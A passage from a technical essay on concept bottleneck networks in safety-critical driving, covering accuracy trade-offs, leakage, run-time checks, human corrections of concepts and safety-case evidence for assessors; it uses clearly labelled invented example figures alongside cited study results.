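Engineers can separate the three losses by training one head on the true concept values, one on the soft values that $g$ predicts, and one on those predictions after thresholding. They test each version on the same new images and compare it with an unrestricted network, which goes from image to answer without concepts. The heads should be flexible for these measurements, because otherwise the engineers might mistake the limits of a linear head for a missing concept.

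All the numbers in this example are invented. A network has to choose "stop" or "continue" at junctions, and the test set has 10,000 images:

| Input to the decision head | Right answers | Difference from the unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| None (unrestricted network) | 9,700 | |
| True concept values | 9,500 | −200 |
| Predicted soft values | 9,400 | −300 |
| Predicted hard values | 9,100 | −600 |

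At first sight, missing concepts cost 2 points, the errors of $g$ cost 1 and thresholding costs 3, so the engineers would start with the thresholds. But leaked information may have helped the head with soft values, which would make $g$ look better and the thresholds look worse than they are. To check, the engineers can separate the images for which all the hard values are correct from the rest:

| Input to the decision head | Right answers, all concepts correct (9,000 images) | Right answers, at least one concept wrong (1,000 images) |
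|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 8,600 | 900 |
| Predicted soft values | 8,780 | 620 |
| Predicted hard values | 8,600 | 500 |

In the first group, the hard values are the true values, so the heads that use them do equally well, assuming they learned the same rule. The head with soft values gets 180 more images right. If the other heads already make the best use of the true concepts, these answers must come from information that the named concepts do not contain. In the second group, the errors of $g$ lose 280 right answers and thresholding loses another 120. The corrected split is 2.0 points for missing concepts, 2.8 for $g$ and 1.2 for thresholding, so the engineers should start with $g$. Some of the 620 right answers may also depend on leakage, in which case the share due to $g$ is even larger.

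Missing concepts lower accuracy by at least 2 points. The unrestricted network makes some errors because it misreads blurred images, and the head given true concept values avoids these. If every image contains enough information for the right answer, the missing concepts account for all 500 errors in the second row, and a better unrestricted network would widen the gap. For the same reason, the concept list may be incomplete even if the head with true values beats the unrestricted network.

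Thresholding can remove useful uncertainty as well as leakage. A score of 0.55 for "ambulance" may reflect an ambiguous image, and the head can use that uncertainty to make a better prediction. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that soft concepts have and hard ones lack, which would include such uncertainty. For traceability, it is better to separate the two, since uncertainty about whether an image shows an ambulance is still information about that concept. The 2022 experiments show one way to use uncertainty without passing on the scores. The researchers ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random parts switched off, applied the threshold each time, and combined the results. On two datasets with ambiguous concepts, this recovered some of the accuracy lost to thresholding. On data with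 uninformative concepts, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the method had not reintroduced leakage.

### X-rays and birds in 2020

Ordinary neural networks soon overtook the concept-based systems of 2009, and many researchers concluded that using concepts meant giving up accuracy. Koh and colleagues challenged this with two datasets: 36,369 knee x-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, and lower is better in both columns:

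| Network | Error in x-ray grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted, with concept prediction as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network, and with sequential training they needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. But they had also learned from concept labels, which the ordinary network never saw. The network in the last row had the same labels, so it makes a fairer comparison. Against it, the bottlenecks' advantage on x-rays shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. On birds, their shortfall grows to 7.8 points with independent training, the scheme that suits traceability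 best.

Koh and colleagues also sketched a theory of when a bottleneck helps. They assumed that the concepts are noisy linear functions of $d$ input values, and that the answer is a noisy linear function of the $k$ concepts. With plenty of training data, the error above the best achievable level then satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, unrestricted model}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

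where $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and $r = 0.1$, the bound is also 0.1. The bottleneck then has at most a tenth of the excess error, because clean concept labels teach it more than noisy answers do. The theory assumes that the answer depends on the image only through the concepts, so it leaves out the loss from missing ones.

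Both datasets also have unusually complete concept lists. Radiologists use the ten findings directly when they grade a knee. For the birds, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, so the true attributes nearly identify the species by themselves. The loss on birds must therefore come mainly from $g$. Engineers with a less complete list should expect a larger loss than on either dataset.

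### Concept embeddings and a benchmark with a known rule

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented concept embedding models as a way to go "beyond" the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. These models pass $f$ a vector for each concept. On the celebrity photographs, with six concepts for 256 classes, their model was 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with an incomplete list of concepts, models with extra vector capacity were up to 45 points more accurate than those with one value per concept. All the models predicted the concepts about equally well, so better concept recognition does not explain the gains.

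The researchers' explanation is that the vectors preserve more of the image. They estimated how much information the concept values shared with the image during training. This amount kept rising for models with vectors, while models with one value per concept tended to discard information. The data-processing inequality requires such a difference, since a head can only beat the limit of an incomplete concept list if it receives information beyond the listed concepts. In another test, they trained an embedding model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, and a simple classifier could then predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They took this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable. For a trace, it means that the values named after 28 attributes also contain a good deal of information about the other 84.

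Four years later, Skirzyński and colleagues could test this explanation on their fictional robots, because they knew the true rule. They trained the same kinds of network once with all the concepts in the rule and once with the list that leaves out four foot types. Their unrestricted network reached 88%:

| Network | All concepts in the rule | Some foot types missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 84.5% | 77.6% |
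| Ordinary bottleneck, every concept corrected | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 85.8% |

Errors in $g$ lowered the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy by 7.5 points with the full list and 8.1 points with the shorter one. With perfect concept values, the missing foot types still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. As the inequality predicts, this loss was concentrated among the robots with uncovered feet. With every concept corrected, the bottleneck was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

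The embedding model did much better than the ordinary bottleneck when concepts were missing from the list, but had no advantage when the list was complete. Its extra accuracy therefore seems to come from information outside the list, not from better use of the listed concepts.

### Comparing models at a fixed number of concepts

Many label-free models, which use machine-generated concepts and labels, were nearly as accurate as unrestricted networks. Random concepts can also reach this accuracy if the head is free to use many of them, so *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts a model uses to predict a class. For a linear head, this is the average number of nonzero weights per class.

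Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) adopted this measure in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* because a model can score well by drawing a little on every concept. Their model places concepts in a curved space where general concepts enclose specific ones. With tight limits on the number of concepts, it rivalled label-free models built on networks with 20 times as much training data. Without a limit, it reached 72.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An older label-free method reached 69.5% with the same image network and 67.9% with another network trained on the same images. Changing only the image network thus moved that method's result by 1.6 points, so a fair estimate of the accuracy lost has to use the same network for both models being compared.

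Limiting the number of concepts does not prevent leakage, because it does not limit how much information each value can hold. Five soft scores with two decimal places can hold 33 bits, while choosing among 100 classes takes fewer than 7. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* compared several methods at five concepts per decision, but left out the version of *VLG-CBM* that conditions its concepts on the class, on the grounds that leakage made it "effectively a black-box".

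In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy on three image datasets rose with the number of concepts and nearly levelled off at 300, regardless of the number of classes. The method chooses the concepts that best reconstruct the image network's internal values, so accuracy probably levels off once the concepts reproduce most of those values. If the concepts were chosen to describe the classes, datasets with more classes would probably need more concepts.

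*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that restricting a network to concepts often makes it less accurate, and proposes training the head to imitate an unrestricted teacher network. Unlike a side channel, this adds no unnamed inputs. The teacher can help the head find a better rule, but the head cannot distinguish two images with the same concept values. The method therefore cannot make up for missing concepts unless the concept scores leak additional information about the image.

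### Two claims about different models

Several results support the researchers who deny that using concepts must reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues saw no overall conflict between accurate answers and accurate concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that their design need not compromise on either. Stammer and colleagues reported in 2026 that small sets of discovered concepts match or exceed their teacher network.

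Even a strict concept bottleneck can outperform an unrestricted network. Skirzyński and colleagues had networks check whether handwritten Sudoku boards were valid, which requires every row, column and block to be correct. The concept bottleneck used 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The networks could leave boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of those they labelled. The concept bottleneck labelled 79.8% of the boards and the unrestricted network 2.6%, probably because the unrestricted network had to learn the whole rule at once. Dividing a task can make learning much easier when the task is a simple combination of named parts.

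Espinosa Zarlenga, however, defended leakage in 2026 on the grounds that strict bottlenecks lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. He notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, even in the papers that introduced them. In his experiments, the networks that leaked least also lost the most accuracy when concepts were missing. This is compatible with his earlier claim, because concept embeddings avoid the loss by letting other information through.

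Much of the dispute disappears when the comparisons are set side by side:

| Comparison | Information beyond the named concepts | Result for the concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues: x-rays, sequential training, against an unrestricted network | Possible, through soft scores | Slightly better |
| Costa de Araujo and colleagues: traffic signs, hard values, against a plain network | Very little | 1.7 points worse |
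| Skirzyński and colleagues: robots, complete list, against an unrestricted network | Possible, through soft scores | 3.5 points worse |
| Koh and colleagues: birds, independent training, against an unrestricted network | Little | 6.5 points worse |
| Espinosa Zarlenga: birds, 22 concepts, against a network with 500 unnamed values added | Little | 25.7 points worse |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues: celebrities, six concepts, against a network without concepts | A great deal, through vectors | 5 points better |
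| Stammer and colleagues: discovered concepts, against a teacher on the same frozen network | The concepts get names only afterwards | About equal |

The last two rows show that a network can display concepts without losing accuracy, but engineers could not trace a requirement through either model in the way they need. The models in the first four rows come closer to allowing that. Those rows suggest an accuracy loss of 0 to about 7 points when the concept list is nearly complete, and the fifth row suggests a much larger loss when it is not. These tasks differ too much to predict the loss for a new system, so it is worth training the head three times on the system's own data.

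### Misses on the critical class

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it counts all errors alike. Roadwork signs make up 3.8% of the German test images, so a classifier could miss every one and still score 96.2%. Engineers should therefore repeat the whole diagnosis for each hazard, counting misses on the images relevant to that hazard.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images in the invented example require a stop. The unrestricted network makes 300 errors, and two versions of the bottleneck, with different thresholds, each make 900:

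| Network | Accuracy | Missed stops | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 97% | 10 | 290 |
| Bottleneck, version A | 91% | 35 | 865 |
| Bottleneck, version B | 91% | 5 | 895 |

Version B is far less accurate than the unrestricted network but misses fewer stops. That might be acceptable for a slow delivery vehicle, though unnecessary stops can cause rear-end collisions. The engineers would need more images, since the difference between 10 and 5 misses could easily be chance. They should also adjust the unrestricted network's threshold in the same way before comparing the two, because it may also miss fewer stops if it is allowed to make more unnecessary stops.

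Version A is the harder case, because the engineers might still prefer it for being easier to check. Let $M_c$ be the number of stops it misses, $M_u$ the number the unrestricted network misses, and $q$ the share of its own misses that checks on the concept values catch in time. The bottleneck is safer only if

$$(1-q)\,M_c < M_u.$$

If the bottleneck network has 35 misses and the unrestricted network has 10, the checks would have to catch more than 71% of the bottleneck network's misses to leave fewer than 10. If the unrestricted network has its own monitor, $M_u$ includes only the misses that monitor doesn't catch, so the checks have to catch an even larger share.

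Whether checking the concept values can reduce the misses depends on their cause. If 20 of the 35 happen because the list lacks a concept, all the concept values on those images may be correct. Checking them would then reveal no errors, and at least 20 misses would remain, twice as many as with the unrestricted network. Version A would be the worse choice until the engineers added the missing concept. If the misses come from $g$, the engineers can look for the weak concept, retrain it, count the misses again and use the new count to compare the versions.

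The comparison can also change in unfamiliar conditions. Koh and colleagues pasted their birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had one type of background in training and another in the test. The unrestricted network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the independent bottleneck 48.2%, although the unrestricted network had been more accurate on the original photographs. Many species share each attribute, so each one appeared against many backgrounds in training and the bottleneck relied less on the background. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes. An engineer should therefore count missed stops in snow, at night and in unfamiliar towns before deciding that the more accurate network is safer.

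## Checking and correcting concepts in operation

A concept bottleneck that misses more stops than an unrestricted network can still be safer if the car catches enough of its mistakes in time. An unrestricted network gives the rest of the car only a final answer to check, whereas a bottleneck also outputs named values that software can compare with rules or other sensors and that a person can correct.

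### Rules about which concepts can occur together

Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose five run-time rules for their traffic-sign classifier, one for each group of concepts. The rules follow from the catalogue of signs. For example, a sign may have up to three digits because there is a 120 km/h limit. If the predicted values break a rule, the system raises a flag. Three of the classifier's mistakes show what the rules can catch:

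| Rule | Priority road, read as No entry | End of 80 km/h limit, red border added | Roadwork, read as Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one main colour | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Exactly one shape | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| At most one border colour | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| At most three digits | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| At most three symbols | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The first two rules catch the priority sign, where the concept predictor $g$ detected no concepts. The missing white border doesn't break any rule, because some signs have no border and the rules have to hold for all 43 classes.

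These rules are loose. By the count used earlier, about 11.7 million combinations of the 43 concepts satisfy all five rules, but only 43 of those combinations describe a real sign. Engineers could tighten the check by accepting only those 43. This would catch the added red border on the 80 km/h sign, since no sign in the catalogue has that combination of red border and diagonal stripes. It would also reject all 57 images that the classifier labelled correctly from wrong concepts, assuming the decision head $f$ labels each of the 43 correct rows correctly. The number of the 285 wrong labels it would catch depends on how often the wrong values match another sign.

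The roadwork sign passes even the strict check because its predicted values match the Yield row. These rules detect only inconsistent sets of concepts, so they miss sets that are consistent but wrong.

A related problem is that $g$ has no output for a concept that is hidden from view. Sinha and Zhang describe experiments in which networks still output values for a concept after the part of the image containing it was masked. If snow covers the construction symbol, every rule receives the same input as if there were no symbol. Engineers could train $g$ to output "not visible" as a third value and require a hand-over to the driver when it does, but they would need labels for that value.

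### Comparing a concept with a second source

To catch a consistent mistake, the car needs other information about the same thing. Suppose a map shows that the car is on the main carriageway of a motorway, where a Yield sign is implausible because drivers hardly ever have to give way. The software could then reject the reading and prompt the driver to take over, as it should have done for the roadwork sign anyway. The map could confirm the roadworks only if somebody had already entered them.

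Numeric concepts are easier to compare because they have units. In the braking example, the car has to brake before the obstacle is closer than 28.25 m, and it brakes when its distance estimate falls to 30 m. If the camera's estimate is 31 m while a radar measures 28.5 m, a rule that uses the smaller value makes the car brake in time. Engineers could not write such a rule for an unnamed feature inside an ordinary network.

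The benefit depends on how often both sources fail together. If the camera and the radar each overestimate the distance on one approach in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both do so on one approach in a million. But if heavy spray causes both to overestimate it on one approach in 10,000, the joint failure rate is at least a hundred times higher. Using the smaller value also makes the car brake when either sensor underestimates the distance, so the engineers have to count underestimates too.

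Past mistakes can also help catch new ones. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that compares the internal encoding of a new image with those of images on which the network made known errors. If the new image is similar, the system can flag it or reuse the earlier correction. An engineer could store the missed roadwork sign to catch similar mistakes, although the memory does not help with kinds of mistakes nobody has found yet. Flagging would be easier to justify than automatic correction, which changes concept values based on a similarity score that no requirement covers.

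### Correcting a concept by hand

In an intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one, and $f$ computes the output again. With hard concepts or probabilities, the new value is 0 or 1. Logits are unbounded, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

The corrections in "Concept Bottleneck Models" were meant for experts such as radiologists, but no expert took part in the experiments. The researchers simulated the corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. For the knee x-rays, they used held-out images to choose an order of corrections, then followed it for every patient. Two corrections reduced the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who sees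 that a wing is red also knows that it isn't black. They chose which groups to correct at random, and the error fell substantially only after several corrections. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

The training scheme also affected how much corrections helped. On the x-rays, the independently trained network was slightly worse than the others before any corrections but better once all ten findings were right. Its head had learned from true values, which are what corrections supply.

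Checking all 112 bird attributes would take a person a long time, so it matters which ones they check first. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to choose the order. The simplest starts with the concepts whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. On the bird data, this method halved the error after 12 corrections, while a random order took 43. When whole groups of concepts were corrected at once, it took 7 of the 28 groups, while a random order took 11.

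Another method estimates how much each correction would change the answer. Let $\hat y$ be the current class probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=1}$ and $\hat y_{i=0}$ the probabilities after setting concept $i$ to "yes" or "no". The score for concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y) + (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the junction example, suppose "an ambulance is visible" has a probability of 0.5 and "an ambulance is approaching at right angles" has 0.2. The first method would ask about the visible ambulance, although the answer may not affect what the car does. The second would probably ask about the approaching one, since a "yes" means that the car must stop. This method worked best on images of skin disease, though with a smaller advantage over random order. It runs $f$ up to 226 times for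 112 concepts, which is usually cheap compared with a person's time.

Both methods work poorly on confident mistakes. If the construction symbol has a probability of 0.01, the first method puts it near the end of the list, and the second gives a "yes" almost no weight. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the values furthest from the truth first. This did exceptionally well on every dataset, but nobody can use it in operation because it requires knowing the true values.

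### Partial corrections that make the answer worse

Correcting one concept can make the final output wrong if another concept is still wrong. Suppose the traffic light is described by two hard concepts, "red" and "governs our lane", and the car must stop only if both are true. The light is green and governs the car's lane, but $g$ outputs true for "red" and false for "governs our lane". Both values are wrong, yet the car correctly continues. If someone corrects only the lane, $f$ receives true for both concepts and the car brakes at a green light. Correcting the colour as well fixes this.

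This can happen in a perfectly designed decision head, but unnamed inputs add another cause. A head may learn to combine a concept value, including its typical errors, with information from a side channel. A correction then changes one of the two and leaves the other as it was. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied networks with such a side channel. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

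$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the average task loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ the loss before them. A positive value means that the corrections made the answers worse on average.

Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the new paper, had earlier proposed two conditions for benign leakage. The new paper proves that even if one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly, correcting the concepts can increase the squared error by any amount.

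For their experiment on birds, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts and trained three networks on each. One had no special training for corrections. The second had an extra loss for errors made when every concept is correct, which Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended. The third also had a penalty for each single correction that makes the answer worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

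where $\ell_S$ is the loss on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The researchers then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss after each step:

| | Trained for full correction | Trained for full and partial correction |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with at least one harmful stage | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of the largest harm on the way | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
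| Accuracy without corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |

With the first kind of training, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss slightly, but in nearly every order of correction, the loss at some stage was higher than with no correction. The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any increase in loss counts as harm, however small, and a higher loss need not change the answer. But the loss is an average over images, so even at a stage that counts as safe, corrections may have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

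Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required. The extra training also made the concept predictions less accurate than they were without it. This makes it a poor choice for a traceable design, since on the road $f$ will nearly always receive uncorrected predictions.

### Corrections on noisy images

People are most likely to step in and correct concepts when conditions are bad, which is also when some networks respond worst to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with random black and white specks. A person can often still read such an image and correct the concepts. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, accuracy on noisy images rose to match accuracy on clean ones as more concepts were corrected, but in a concept embedding model it stayed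 well below even after every concept was right.

In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction replaces the predicted value with a constant, so once all the concepts are corrected, noise in the image no longer affects the input to $f$. In an embedding model, a correction only selects one of two vectors, both of which the network computed from the noisy image. The unnamed information in the selected vector improves accuracy on clean images but causes the head to make errors on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

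Their remedy splits each vector into a constant part $\bar{\mathbf c}_i$ and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image, for both "present" and "absent". The network reduces the second part when it is unsure about the concept:

$$\mathbf c_i = \bar{\mathbf c}_i + \big(1 - h(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x),$$

where $h(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.95, about 71% of it remains. On noisy images of animals, with only a tenth of the concepts on the list, corrections made this model up to about 48 points more accurate than the embedding model.

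Much of the problem remains even with this remedy. With a quarter of the bird concepts, both models were right on about 74% of clean images. Before any corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced this to 24.1% for the embedding model and 29.7% for the new one. A network that is confidently wrong about a strange image also keeps most of the misleading information. In a car, snow or glare could have the same effect as the noise, so a correction that works in clear conditions may fail when visibility is poor.

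### Whether people make the right corrections

The experiments so far used stored labels in place of people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested 705 people. One group classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and the other sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items with one of four kinds of support, and the network was right on eight of them. It used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

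| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The network's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, and they did not differ significantly overall. But when the network was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. For birds, the two groups who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while those who saw only the answer did not. The supported groups again did not differ significantly from one another.

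About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. In the bird task, the group as a whole changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts are vaguer, the figures were 22% and 9%, and changing a concept did not improve the answers.

Excluding the people who never changed a concept raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% of those who saw only the answer. This comparison is weaker, because people who use the controls may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole difference, since the same exclusion did not help with emails. They conclude that concepts help when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts, and actually use the controls.

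### Forcing a concept as a test

A driver has hardly any time to correct a value while the car is moving. If the driver takes two seconds to notice a wrong value on a display and change it, a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m, which is the full distance available when braking should begin. A driver who sees an ambulance will brake without first editing the "ambulance" value. A remote operator has even less time because of the radio link's delay, but could help a stationary car by confirming which lane a traffic light governs. A second sensor can replace a value quickly enough, but it then becomes part of the software and needs its own requirements.

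In driving, interventions are therefore mostly useful before release, to test whether the output depends on a concept as required. For the requirement to stop for ambulances, engineers could take recorded images of junctions without an ambulance, set "an ambulance is approaching at right angles" to "yes", and leave the other concepts as the network computed them. They would then check that the output is "stop" for every image.

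In a strict bottleneck with four hard concepts, the sixteen-row table already settles this, and the test mainly confirms that the released software matches the design. The test matters more for soft concepts, embeddings and side channels, where the other inputs to $f$ vary from image to image and the test can only sample them. If 3,000 independent images produce no failures, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar images would produce one.

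With soft concepts, the engineers should force each concept to the lowest score that still counts as "yes". A head that stops the car at a score of 0.99 may keep driving at 0.6, so a test at the 95th percentile, the value Koh and colleagues used for corrections, could miss the fault. Partial corrections can be harmful, which is a reason to force concepts in combination as well as singly. Leakage poisoning is a reason to repeat the test on images taken in snow, glare and darkness.

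The test also needs a control, because a head might output "stop" whenever its input looks unusual. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used one when it tested corrections on photographs of birds and everyday objects. The experiment raised the scores of all concepts that the labels marked as present, then repeated this with shuffled labels, which raised the same number of concepts per image but without regard to their meaning. The results indicated that the improvement depended on raising the right concepts. For the ambulance, engineers could force randomly chosen concepts that should not make the car stop. If the head outputs "stop" just as often, passing the first test is weak evidence that it responds to the right concept.

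Forcing a concept's value bypasses the concept predictor $g$, so a network can pass the test without recognising an ambulance. To test both halves of the network together, engineers have to change the image, as Gagvani and colleagues did when they turned green lights red. If the car stops when engineers force the ambulance concept but drives on when they add an ambulance to the image, the fault is probably in $g$.

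## Presenting the trace to an assessor

An assessor uses documents, test results and the engineers' answers to decide whether a network meets its safety requirements. With a concept bottleneck, the assessor can follow the recorded links from a hazard to the outputs of the concept predictor $g$, but not into $g$'s weights.

### Following the links

Suppose the assessor chooses the requirement that the traffic-sign classifier detect roadwork signs:

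| Link | What the assessor would ask for | What the concept layer supplies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement to concept requirements | Reasons why these concepts, at these recalls, are enough | The Roadwork row in the table of signs, and an error budget | Whether the list of concepts is complete |
| Concept requirement to data and test result | Labelled images, labelling rules and results | A separate recall for each concept | Whether $g$ responds to the concept or to something that accompanies it |
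| Concepts to decision head | A list of every input to $f$, and a check of $f$ against the requirements | Few enough inputs to check in full | Leakage, if the concepts are soft |
| Concept predictor to weights | The weights that fulfil each concept requirement | Nothing | How $g$ computes the concepts |

At the top of the chain, the assessor can compare the four concept requirements with the official drawing of the sign. Some of the engineers' choices, such as the threshold of 0.5 and the rule that a sign has at most three symbols, don't follow from any higher requirement. Under DO-178C these are derived requirements, so the safety assessment has to cover them.

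For the construction symbol, the engineers should be able to produce the test images, the number of physical signs they show, the rule for labelling the images, the version of $g$ and the measured recall. The assessor should also be able to pick an image and trace it back to the requirement it tests. If the engineers copied the labels from the table of signs, the assessor will also need to know in which photographs the symbol is visible.

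The link from the concepts to $f$ can be as good as in ordinary software. Dmitriev and colleagues found that DO-178C's two coverage checks, on low-level requirements and on code structure, are uninformative for a trained network. Both checks are informative if $f$ is a table of rules. Each row is then a low-level requirement with its own test, and a branch that no test reaches may be an unwanted function. The decision head that Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained is a small neural network, so engineers would have to replace it with rules or run it on every combination of concepts that the system accepts.

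The last link is missing because nobody could write $g$ from "report the construction symbol", so it is not a low-level requirement for $g$. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that concept whitening, a method that aligns a network's internal features with concepts, might help. It could show where in the network a concept appears, but the assessor would still not know how the weights before that point recognise it. Engineers can link the file of weights to a training run and test results, which identifies the network they tested but does not explain why it works.

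### Which goals the evidence supports

A safety case organises such evidence into an argument. Costa de Araujo and colleagues use a structure from Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. It is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller goals until evidence can support each one, and records the assumptions along the way. The top goal, G1, is that the machine-learning system satisfies its safety requirements in a defined context. Five goals support it, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues say that concepts help with four of them:

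| Goal | Evidence from the concept layer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the specification is adequate | A table that describes each sign by its concepts | It describes signs, not photographs of them |
| G4: the design is adequate | A readable layer, and rules on its values | The plain network was more accurate |
| G5: tests show that the system meets its requirements | A recall for each concept | Concepts that always occur together |
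| G6: the system handles problems in operation | The same rules, applied while driving | Wrong values that form a valid sign |

Schwalbe and Schels's template directly requires evidence that a network uses correct concepts. Engineers who use Burton and Herd's main goals have to distribute this evidence among the goals, because none of them directly requires it.

For G2, Costa de Araujo and colleagues claim that concepts make it possible to "fully specify" images. This is too strong, because the table doesn't define what a construction symbol looks like at night or through a dirty lens. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what engineers intend and what they specify. Concepts narrow this gap for whole signs, but a smaller gap remains for each symbol.

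Burton and Herd also include a subgoal under G2 that engineers should know the network's limits well enough to keep the rest of the system safe. Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not claim this subgoal, but concept recalls could help meet it. For example, if recall for construction symbols is low in heavy rain, the engineers of the driving assistant know that a sign classified as "Yield" in those conditions may be a roadwork sign.

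Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not list G3, which concerns the data, although they note that concept labels make it easier to analyse which situations a dataset covers. Leaving it out seems right, because Burton and Herd want evidence that the images represent the operating conditions and that the labels are accurate, and a concept layer adds 43 labels per image that could be wrong. The engineers can use those labels to count, for example, how many construction symbols appear in snow, but they need other evidence that there are enough.

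The doubt about G4 is serious because its subgoal is that the chosen technology is "inherently sufficient" for the safety requirements, and a readable layer does not make the network sufficient. An assessor should ask why the engineers chose a design that misses more roadwork signs than the plain network. The engineers could answer with a count of the misses that the concept checks catch. The run-time rules support both G4 and G6, so a mistake in them would weaken both goals, and the assessor should not count them as two independent safeguards.

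### How sure the assessor can be

Following earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues, Burton and Herd describe a separate argument for believing the safety case. This argument covers the stated context, the evidence, and the inferences that connect evidence to goals. The concept layer helps most with one inference, that correct concepts lead to a correct answer, because engineers can check $f$ on every accepted input. The concept layer cannot show that the stated context is right, for example that the assistant will operate only by day.

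To judge the evidence, Burton and Herd use a scale of uncertainty that Dow proposed in 2012. Applied to the construction symbol, the four levels raise different questions:

| Level | Question about the construction symbol | How engineers could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: chance and statistical confidence | How precisely do the tests measure its recall? | Test more physical signs |
| 3: completeness of the evidence | Do the tests show recognition of the symbol or of the whole sign? | Edit the symbol out, or put it on another sign |
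| 4: knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work | Could an unlisted feature or condition matter? | Analyse the domain again and monitor cars on the road |

A high recall with a narrow confidence interval addresses only the first two levels. Concepts help at level 3 because they give the engineers a named feature to remove or add. At level 4, the list of concepts is one of the things in doubt.

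Burton and Herd also express the acceptance condition as a probability. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$P\bigl(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\bigr) \ge AC.$$

$i$ is an input, $M$ is the network, $A$ is the set of assumptions about where and how the network operates, and $G$ is the guarantee it must meet. $AC$ is the required probability of success. Engineers estimate the left side from test images, usually weighting each image equally, but the car may encounter a different mix of conditions from the one in the test images.

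Suppose the classifier misses 1% of roadwork signs by day and 10% at night, and one sign in ten appears at night. It then misses $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$ of signs overall, nearly twice what a daytime test shows. Even with a concept layer, someone has to test at night to discover this. The layer can then show whether the extra misses come from the symbol, the colours or the shape, so the engineers know what to improve.

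### What the road standards ask for

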